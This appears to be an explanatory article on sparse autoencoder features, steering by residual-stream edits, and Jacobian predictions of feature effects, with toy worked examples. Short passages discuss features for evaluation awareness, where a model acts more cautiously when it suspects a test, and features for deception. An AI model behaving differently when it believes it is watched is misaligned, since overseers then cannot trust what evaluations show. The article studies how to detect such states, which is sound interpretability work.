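# Steering sparse autoencoder features with Jacobians and residual-stream edits to characterise model states

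## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what is meant by a model's state?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a learned set, which may contain millions. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program, or signs that a conversation is a test. Researchers use features to describe the condition a model is in when it produces an answer. They look at which features are active. They also change a feature while the model runs, which is called steering, or compute a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, to predict how a small change would affect later activations. The conclusions these methods can support depend on what a feature is, how it got its name, and what it means to say that a model is in a certain state.

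### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

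after attention = before + Attention(before)

after the layer = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The attention step brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately. Real models also rescale the vector, which the formula leaves out. Because each layer only adds to the vector, its value at any depth is the token's starting representation plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A researcher can also add a vector, and later layers will process it along with the rest.

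After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. An "effect on the output" often means a change in a logit or in the log-probability computed from the logits.

Reading the residual stream one number at a time does not work well because no operation in it singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, models also represent more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large models. They point out that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs does not prove the hypothesis that motivated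 them.

### From activation to features and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder E turns an activation h into a list z of feature activations, one for each feature:

z = E(h) = ReLU(Wh + c)

Here W and c are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder D then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum plus a fixed bias b:

D(z) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction which that feature writes in the residual stream. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error:

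e = h − D(z)

Training makes e small and penalises total feature activation, so that the SAE reconstructs each activation from few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each zᵢ by the length of its decoder vector dᵢ before penalising it. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

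For example, suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and an SAE has three features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no bias. If h = (2, 1) and the encoder computes 1.1, −0.3 and 1.2 before the ReLU, the ReLU sets −0.3 to zero. The reconstruction is then 1.1 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.82, 0.96), and the error is (0.18, 0.04).

A TopK SAE enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. With k = 1 in the toy case, only the 1.2 remains, the reconstruction becomes (0.72, 0.96), and the error grows to (1.28, 0.04). Published TopK SAEs commonly use a k between 32 and 150, according to Barez and colleagues. TopK also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which shrinks activations even when the feature is plainly present. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to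 zero.

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier found features in a one-layer toy transformer, but it was not obvious that the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired (had a nonzero activation). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% may remain in the error term, which no feature describes.

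Coverage was also incomplete. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. A feature that exists but doesn't fire is also weak evidence, because of what researchers call absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, a "starts with S" feature may stay at zero on the word "short" because a feature for "short" fires instead.

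### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers usually start by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they share. When there are millions of features, researchers have a language model do this.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a procedure for describing features and testing the descriptions. One model receives up to ten of the strongest examples for a feature, plus five from each quarter of its activation range, and writes a one-sentence description. A different model receives only that sentence and new excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. The excerpts include up to 50 that activate it and 50 random ones that do not. They also include a harder set, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder vector is active.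 This set is included because a vague description, such as "text about places", can be enough to distinguish a feature's excerpts from random text but not from those of similar features.

The tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes are another kind of evidence about the feature. Multiplying the vector by the model's final matrix gives the tokens whose logits it would raise if no later layer intervened. These tokens need not match the texts that activate the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well its activations match its promoted tokens, and an output score, for how well those tokens match the effect of steering the feature on the generated text. Features with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. A label based on activating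 texts is therefore a poor guide to what increasing the feature will do.

Labels can also change under testing, as happened with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it firing on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. They then found that it fired on division by zero, which involves no misspelling, and settled on the label "code error". They had not shown that it covers every kind of code error, and suspected that other features cover some of them.

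*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which can be wrong in several ways. The language models that write the descriptions are prone to unfaithful explanations (*DECODE*, 2026). One description may fit several unrelated features. The examples that activate a feature most strongly may also not be typical. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to that bridge, but also weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

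A label that passes such tests may still belong to a feature that another training run would not find. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same when researchers retrain it from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the labels of features that recur across runs with the labels of those that do not, keeping only labels that predicted reasonably well when a feature fires. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A good prediction score therefore shows that a label fits a feature in one SAE, but not that the feature is a fixed part of the model.

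### What counts as a state

A model state is a condition, inferred from activations, that makes the model more likely to produce certain outputs. To test a claim about a state, a researcher has to specify a readout, such as the activation of one feature or a group of features, and the outputs that should become more or less likely when the readout is high. This definition doesn't require the model to have experiences, or beliefs in the human sense.

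Awareness of being tested is one example. The readout might be a feature that fires on prompts resembling an evaluation, and the outputs might include a remark that the scenario looks artificial, or more cautious behaviour than usual. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes how the interpretability team usually finds such features. The team collects transcripts with worrying behaviour, looks for the important features active in them, and often ends up with features for general propensities such as evaluation awareness or distress.

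A simple readout of whether a model represents an action as unsafe does not need an SAE. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal direction, from work by Arditi and colleagues (2024). It is the average residual stream over prompts that a model refuses, minus the average over matched prompts that it answers. The readout measures how far a new activation extends along this vector. The name "refusal direction" goes a little beyond the evidence, because if the refused prompts are also the harmful ones, the vector may mark harm in the request, the model's tendency to decline, or some mixture.

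SAE features have a similar ambiguity. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of security holes. We cannot tell from such a feature's activity whether a model is about to write unsafe code or is reading an article about it. The team warned against reading too much into the features they found for lying and deception, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

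States also tend to last longer than a token, whereas a standard SAE processes one token position at a time. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the choice of a particular word. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme trained an SAE on residual-stream activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. They compared it with a standard SAE, both trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a short exchange in which an assistant answers a number puzzle wrongly. The standard SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles.

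A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were less useful for identifying a turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features. Averaging seems to bring out the general character of a turn but lose some of its details, which may be worthwhile for questions about states.

### Present, effective, used

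Suppose a feature labelled "evaluation" fires while a model behaves unusually well. One might draw at least three claims from this. The first is that the activations contain information about being tested. A stronger claim is that this information affects the output, so changing the feature would change what the model writes. The strongest is that the model normally uses the feature this way, so the feature led to the good behaviour on this prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for sentiment: a feature may predict a text's sentiment, allow someone to steer sentiment, or carry the model's own judgement of it, and each claim needs its own test.

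Activations can support the claim that information is present in a model. If a feature, or a simple classifier trained on the residual stream, reliably separates test prompts from ordinary ones on new examples, then the activations contain something that distinguishes the two. It may be a superficial cue, such as formatting that test prompts happen to share. Later layers also may not use it, since Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain unused information left over from earlier processing.

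Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, a record of activations and outputs cannot establish an effect, however large the record is. The toy residual stream shows why. Suppose the second number, h₂, equalled 1 on every prompt collected. The outputs h₁, h₁ + 5(h₂ − 1) and h₁ − 5(h₂ − 1) would then be identical on every prompt. Adding the third feature's decoder vector, (0.6, 0.8), would change these outputs by 0.6, 4.6 and −3.4 respectively. Because the records are the same in all three cases, no correlation or other statistic computed from them can give the size of the effect, or even its sign.

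How much this matters depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts, and in the median case nearly all of the steering vector lay outside the directions along which those prompts differed. A larger set of prompts would cover more directions, but ordinary confounding would remain, because a feature with no effect on the output can still correlate with it if it tends to fire alongside a feature that does have an effect.

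They also checked predictions against real interventions on four pairs of models and SAEs. When setting a single feature to zero changed the output, a linear fit to the activations predicted the sign of the change correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, perhaps partly because the fit uses only the last token position and so predicts no change for a feature that never fires there.

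In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first for this task by a statistical ranking based on activations barely changed that probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The example is illustrative and was selected after the main analysis, but the sign counts do not depend on it.

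Templeton and colleagues intervened on their code-error feature because tests of when it fired did not show whether it affected behaviour. They clamped the feature, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran. Clamping it high on code without a bug made the model produce a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the result that correct code would have given. They also clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

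These experiments support the claim that both features affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses these features, because they set a feature to ten times its recorded maximum or below zero. The SAE does not produce such values on ordinary text, and its ReLU rules out negative values entirely.

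## How is a feature steered in the residual stream, and how is the change measured?

To find out whether a feature affects what a model writes, researchers run the model on the same prompt with and without an edit to the residual stream and compare the results. The difference is the finite effect, meaning the measured change from an edit of a particular size. A derivative can predict this change without a second run, but only reliably for small edits. The common edits all add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector, but they differ in how large the multiple is and whether it depends on the token.

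### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest edit adds the decoder vector d, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

The sycophancy experiments in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) use this edit. It needs only the decoder vector and applies the same change to every edited token, whether or not the feature was already active there.

Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value a instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues:

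1. Encode the activation h into feature activations z, decode them, and store the reconstruction error e.
2. Replace the chosen feature's activation zᵢ with a, leaving the others alone.
3. Decode the edited list.
4. Add e back and pass the result to the next layer.

Because the decoder is a weighted sum, every term except the chosen feature's cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ

So clamping is also addition, by an amount that varies with the token. Clamping a feature at 4 adds 3 units where its activation was 1, adds 4 where it was 0, and subtracts 2 where it was 6. Adding 3 everywhere would bring the same tokens to 4, 3 and 9. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, adds decoder vectors in its main results but also tries clamping. One version clamps only when the activation is below the target, so it would leave the activation of 6 unchanged. This made no significant difference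 to steering performance.

Clamping can also activate a feature in text where it would normally be inactive. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for addition at five times its recorded maximum while Claude 3 Sonnet worked out the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

Ablation is clamping with a = 0, which gives h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ. It changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. A broader kind of ablation removes everything in h that lies along the feature's direction, giving h′ = h − (h·d)d, where d has length 1. This also removes what other features and the reconstruction error contribute along d.

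### A worked example with the error left out

This example uses the two-number residual stream from before, with h = (2, 1) and decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), but with a simpler encoder. Each feature's activation is now the extent of h along its decoder vector minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The three activations are 1, 0 and 1, which give a reconstruction of (1.6, 0.8) and an error of (0.4, 0.2).

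Raising the third feature from 1 to 4 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.8, 3.4). The decoder vector has length 1, so the edit has length 3. This is 1.34 times the length of the original activation, which is √5, or about 2.24.

If the researcher forgets to add the error back, the next layer receives something else:

| Third feature | Error added back | Error left out |
|---|---|---|
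| Unedited (1) | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Set to 4 | (3.8, 3.4) | (3.4, 3.2) |
| Set to 0 | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, 0) |

Within either column, setting the feature to 4 adds (1.8, 2.4), and setting it to 0 subtracts (0.6, 0.8). Comparing across columns also includes the effect of removing the error term. Going from the original (2, 1) to the ablated reconstruction (1, 0) subtracts (1, 1), of which (0.4, 0.2) is the error term. In a real model this extra change can be large, because the error term can make up much more of the activation than a single feature does.

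Published work handles the SAE's reconstruction error in both ways. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) stores the error before ablating a feature and adds it back afterwards, so that the error at one layer cannot alter the features measured at the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, leave the error out of both runs and compare the ablated reconstruction with an unedited one, so the runs differ at the edited layer only by the feature's contribution.

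The two remedies can still produce different results in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear and the runs start from different vectors. Adding the error back keeps the rest of the activation as the model computed it. Comparing against an unedited reconstruction is fair, but both runs then use altered activations. Adding the error back therefore seems the better default for claims about a deployed model's state.

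Some descriptions leave the baseline unclear. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) sets features to zero, replaces the activation with the resulting reconstruction, and reports how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Unless the probability before zeroing also comes from a reconstruction, the fall includes the effect of the substitution itself.

### Why other features move

Encoding the edited vector (3.8, 3.4) with the same toy SAE gives feature activations of 2.8, 2.4 and 4. The third feature has reached 4 as intended, but the first has risen from 1 to 2.8 and the second from 0 to 2.4, although the edit did not set either of them.

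The decoder vectors are not at right angles. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0) and 0.8 with (0, 1), and multiplying these by the strength of 3 gives the two rises, 1.8 and 2.4. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule as an approximation: steering one feature by α shifts another by about α times the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. The rule is approximate in a real SAE because the encoder weights differ from the decoder vectors and a threshold may hide a small shift. If an SAE has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, its decoder vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

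The next layer receives (3.8, 3.4), not the SAE's description of it, so whether the extra activity matters depends on how later layers respond to those directions. Khan and colleagues have indirect evidence that it matters. They measured the smallest coefficient at which each feature in a set raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many similar decoder vectors nearby tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.55 in the strongest case, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and −0.29 at the same layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that steering such a feature also activates neighbours that promote refusal, but they did not measure what the neighbours did.

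When researchers steer several features together, the size of the combined edit depends on how much the features' decoder vectors overlap. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three features of Qwen3-1.7B at once by adding their decoder vectors, each scaled to length 1. The vectors had pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum had length 1.91, compared with √3 (about 1.73) for three vectors at right angles. A joint coefficient of 500 therefore moves the residual stream by about 955, nearly the same as steering a single feature at 1,000.

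Steering with more features does not reliably strengthen the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) ranked features by statistical association with a target behaviour and steered with the top 100 to 1,500. As the number of features grew, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. Some partly random selections of 100 features also beat the top 100. An SAE can split one concept among several features with similar decoder vectors, and these can rank very differently while steering about equally well. When Liu and colleagues included such neighbours in the selection, success improved in nearly every comparison, though often by only a point or two.

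### Layer, tokens and strength

The effect of a decoder vector can vary with the layer where it is added and the coefficient that scales it. Khan and colleagues tried coefficients up to 20 at several depths. In Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 features never reached the ten-point rise in refusals at layer 20, compared with 27 of 100 at layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, 2 of 75 features failed at layer 20 and 46 of 100 at layer 36. An edit at a later layer has less remaining computation through which to take effect. Residual vectors also usually get longer with depth, so a fixed coefficient makes a smaller relative change in later layers, which may explain part of the pattern.

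Researchers also choose which tokens to edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the vector at every position, including the prompt and the chat template's formatting tokens, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature even at the marker that opens the text. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, edit only the tokens the model generates. Editing the prompt can change how the model represents the request, and every later token can draw on that change through attention. Editing only generated tokens alters the response but leaves the representation of the prompt intact. If the feature concerns recognising a test, a prompt edit may change how the model interprets the scenario, while a generation-only edit acts after the model has processed it.

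Steering strength is the hardest setting to compare between papers. It can be set relative to the length of the residual vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found average lengths over the prompt of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, each at the layer they steered, so they tried coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is more than a quarter of the typical vector's length in the Llama model and well under 1% in the Qwen model. Even within one model, the prompt average can mislead about the strength of steering on generated tokens. In the Qwen model, the vectors for generated tokens had an average length of only about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 was 0.63 times the average length for prompt tokens but 1.19 times the average for generated tokens.

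Another way is to use the feature's natural range. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the decoder vector by the feature's highest activation during training and then by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 1 matches that highest activation. This maximum depends on the text examined, and adding more text can raise it but not lower it. *AxBench* takes its maximum from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and also tests one computed from its own data.

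The two scales measure different things. A setting of 4 would be twice the toy feature's recorded maximum if that maximum were 2, but well within the feature's recorded range if it were 8. In both cases the edit would be 1.34 times as long as h. A report of steering is easiest to interpret when it gives both numbers.

A coefficient is hard to interpret without its scaling rule. Khan and colleagues and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen both steered layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B using SAEs from the same public suite. For 62 of the 100 features Khan and colleagues tested there, a coefficient of 3 or less was enough to affect refusal. With decoder vectors of length 1, an edit of that size is under half a percent of the average residual length of 772. Either the two studies scale their coefficients differently or refusal responds to very small edits.

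A single strength may also suit some features better than others. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that *AxBench* used one strength for all its SAE features. They instead chose a strength between 100 and 575 for each feature, and used human-tagged data to select and label the features. SAE steering then scored close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting. Because they changed the labels as well as the strengths, we cannot credit the gain to strength alone.

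### What to measure after the edit

The most direct way to measure the change is to subtract the activations of the unedited run from those of the edited run at some later layer. The length of the resulting vector shows how much the activations changed, but not what changed. At the edited layer, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report how much longer the activation vector became and its cosine with the original. In the toy example, it became 2.28 times as long, with a cosine of 0.96.

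An SAE at a later layer can describe the change in terms of labelled features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* passes the modified residual stream to the next layer and uses that layer's SAE to measure which features rise or fall. It ablates one feature at a time because two ablations could interfere with each other. This measurement shows which later features the ablated feature affects, but it is limited by the second SAE's missing features and imperfect labels.

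Logits are closer to behaviour and can still be measured without sampling. Hoang and colleagues record the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary, but the difference between two logits is often enough. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies GPT-2 on sentences with two names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". It measures the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Ablating a feature that favours a particular name, at the final token only, reduced this difference by 0.67 on average when that name was correct and had essentially no effect otherwise.

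An edit can clearly change the logits while barely changing what the model writes. Ablating the 15 most selective features together lowered the mean logit difference over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, but the share of correct answers fell only from 100% to 98.4%. If only the two names were possible, the correct name's probability would fall from about 0.976 to 0.965. *From Correlation to Cause* interprets this as redundancy, with other parts of the network also carrying the information. Someone measuring only sampled answers could easily have missed these features.

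Most claims about states, such as whether the model refuses or remarks that it is being tested, still depend on sampled text. Once steering changes a single word, everything after it may differ because the model conditions on that word, so the text mixes the edit's direct effect with the model's reaction to its own altered output. The text also has to be scored. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught 57.5% of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a language model to compare steered with unsteered outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no difference in how they relate to the feature's concept and 4 or more counts as success.

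The score also has to drop when steering breaks the model. *AxBench* has a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, instruction following and presence of the concept, then combines the ratings with a harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A response that repeats "bridge" a hundred times therefore scores zero overall, even though it contains the concept.

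Automatic checks for broken text can miss failures and may also reject successful steering. The detectors Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined test for loops and abnormal length, and they flagged no failures in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Another common check measures how probable the text is under the unsteered model. Khan and colleagues discard very improbable completions as incoherent, along with very short and repetitive ones. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that genuine changes of style tend to be improbable under the unsteered model, so a strict filter may remove some successes.

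Even readable changes may come from the size of the edit and not its direction. To control for this, researchers can steer with a random vector that distorts the residual stream equally. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their three Qwen features together and found that responses to unrelated tasks, such as a recipe for tomato soup, sometimes became sentences filled with placeholders. Suppressing any one feature at the same coefficient left the recipe intact. A detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 completions with the joint edit and in 6 of 2,400 with matched random directions. The joint sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show that direction matters. Random steering also reduced the usual variety of words by about a third.

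### SAE-TS: reading the steered text back

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) develops SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), which measures the effects of steering on sampled text in terms of SAE features. The paper develops the method on Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at layer 12.

They add a steering vector at layer 12 and let the model write short continuations of a prompt, 896 of them with 32 tokens each. They then feed the finished text through the model again, this time without steering, and record the SAE features at layer 12. Averaging over all tokens and texts, and subtracting the same average for text written without steering, gives a list y with one number per feature:

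y = average features of steered text − average features of unsteered text

Reading the text back without steering is the important step because steering itself raises the edited feature. In this second pass, the feature is high only if the model wrote text that activates it.

Steering with a feature can promote something different from what the feature fires on. For example, one feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, and the effects included features for the number two and for the last digit of a year. Chalnev and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, but it fits the distinction between a feature's input and output scores, since the feature detects a month and promotes what usually follows one. The largest effect, more than three times the size of the next, was on a feature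 that has no clear meaning and fires on 45% of tokens, so a large entry in y is not always informative.

They repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. For each they chose the strength that raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 0.5. They then scaled the vectors to length 1 and fitted a linear map from steering vector x to predicted effects ŷ:

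ŷ = xM + b

Each column Mⱼ of the matrix M is the direction in the residual stream that most increases the predicted effect on feature j for a vector of a given length. The list b holds the part of each predicted change that does not depend on the vector. M has the form of a Jacobian, but its entries are fitted to effects measured at one strength per vector, not computed as derivatives.

To steer towards feature j, SAE-TS does not use that feature's decoder vector. It builds a new vector from the map:

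s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The double bars denote length, and a last step rescales s to length 1. The subtracted term is a direction that promotes the changes common to all steering. The formula does not explicitly penalise side effects on other features. Chalnev and colleagues think the rule for strength penalises them indirectly, because a direction that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 rise in loss at a low strength, so its measured effects are small and the fit gives it less weight. A more obvious method, using a pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that changes only feature j, worked much worse.

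SAE-TS was tested on nine steering goals, such as talking about weddings or writing in French. A language model scored each set of continuations for the behaviour and for coherence, and the two scores were multiplied to give a final score between 0 and 1. With each method at its best strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.36 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.13 for the feature's own decoder vector and 0.22 for a contrast vector, made by subtracting average activations on contrasting prompts. On Gemma-2-9B the advantage was smaller. SAE-TS averaged 0.34, the decoder vector 0.22 and the contrast vector 0.25, and the contrast vector scored highest on four of the nine goals.

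Subtracting Mb may slightly inflate the method's scores. Steering with that term alone raised coherence scores, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which the scoring model may have wrongly rated as better writing. SAE-TS can target only features that its measuring SAE contains. The tests used base models without chat training, and the steering goals were unrelated to safety. Still, the results on Gemma-2-2B show that a feature's decoder direction need not be the best one for making the model produce text about that feature.

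## How does a Jacobian predict the effect of changing a feature?

One extra pass to compute derivatives can estimate the effects of changing thousands of features, whereas rerunning the model measures the effect of only one edit at a time. The estimate treats the layers after the edit as linear near the current activation.

### The local Jacobian

Take one prompt, an earlier layer and a later layer. Let f be the function that turns the residual-stream vector h at the earlier layer into the vector at the later one, while the other token positions stay fixed. The local Jacobian J is the matrix of f's derivatives at h. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the later vector changes as the j-th number of h changes. Steering adds αd to h, and for a small α

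f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + αJd

Jd is the change in the later activation per unit of steering strength. Suppose in the toy residual stream J = [[2, 0], [1, −1]], where each inner bracket is a row, and d is again (0.6, 0.8). The first number of Jd is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the second is 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2. Steering at a strength of 0.1 should therefore change the later activation by about (0.12, −0.02).

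Part of this change is the edit itself. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the later vector is h plus whatever the layers in between have added, and J is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of those additions. In this example, the edit accounts for (0.6, 0.8) of the change and the layers for the remaining (0.6, −1), which doubles the edit's first number and more than cancels its second.

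One function with this Jacobian at h = (2, 1) is f(h) = (h₁²/2, h₁ − h₂). At a strength of 0.1, the predicted change is (0.12, −0.02) and the true change is (0.1218, −0.02). At a strength of 3, the edit from the earlier clamping example, the predicted change is (3.6, −0.6) and the true change is (5.22, −0.6). The error in the first output grows with the size of the edit because that output is quadratic in h₁, while the prediction for the second output is exact at any strength because it is linear in h.

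J depends on the prompt as well as the layers, because the derivatives depend on the activations. Some methods average J over many prompts, but the local Jacobian applies to only one prompt. An edit can also affect later token positions through attention. Each pair of edited and affected positions has its own Jacobian, and to first order the effects of editing several positions add up.

### From one feature to another

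A second SAE at the later layer can express the predicted change in terms of features. Its encoder gives each feature a score by multiplying the activation by a row wⱼ of its weight matrix and adding a constant. Steering by α therefore changes the score of later feature j by about α(wⱼ · Jd). Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, collects these rates for all pairs of features in one matrix:

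W = EJD

The columns of D are the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, and the rows of E are the later SAE's encoder vectors. Each entry of W is the derivative of one later feature's score with respect to one earlier feature's activation. Researchers call W an attribution graph because its entries act as weighted links between features.

The score is not yet an activation, because the later SAE still applies ReLU or TopK to it. Suppose it has three features, and their scores follow the linear prediction exactly:

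| Later feature | Encoder row | Score before | Change per unit of strength | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

ReLU has a derivative of 1 where the score is positive and 0 where it is negative. C's score starts out negative, so the derivative of its activation is zero and the Jacobian predicts that C will stay inactive. But C's score crosses zero at a strength of 0.125, and its activation then rises smoothly to 0.3.

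A TopK SAE with k = 2 starts with features A and B selected, and only these two have non-zero derivatives. At a strength of 0.4, C's score overtakes B's, with both at 0.22, so C's activation jumps from 0 to 0.22 and B's drops from 0.22 to 0. No derivative taken before the edit can show this jump. JumpReLU causes a similar jump when a score crosses its threshold. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small open models, Li found that zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. A researcher who keeps the predicted scores of inactive features can at least see which ones are close to activating.

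### One feature forwards, or one output backwards

Researchers rarely need the full Jacobian J, which has more than nine million entries for each pair of positions when the residual stream has 3,072 numbers. They can instead use two computations that need less compute and give different information.

A Jacobian-vector product starts with a feature's decoder vector d and multiplies it by the derivative of each layer in turn, alongside the ordinary forward pass. The result, Jd, gives that feature's effect on every number in the later activation, and therefore on every later feature's score. If the later point is the model's output, Jd gives the feature's effect on every logit.

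The prediction is for a single output F, such as the logit of one word or the difference between two logits. A backward pass from F to the edited layer gives the gradient g, the derivative of F with respect to each number in h. The dot product g·dᵢ is the predicted change in F per unit of steering strength for feature i. After the backward pass, each feature requires only one dot product.

In the toy case, let F be the first number of the later activation plus twice the second. The gradient is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1, 1 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) = (4, −2). Its dot products with the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are 4, −2 and 0.8. The forward calculation gives the same answer for the third feature, because 1.2 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

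A Jacobian-vector product is useful for finding out what a particular "evaluation" feature does, while a backward pass is useful for finding which features make the model more likely to call a scenario artificial. With an SAE of 16,384 features, steering each one separately would take 16,384 runs per prompt, compared with one backward pass. Both computations predict logits or activations but not sampled text, because token choice is not a smooth function of the activations.

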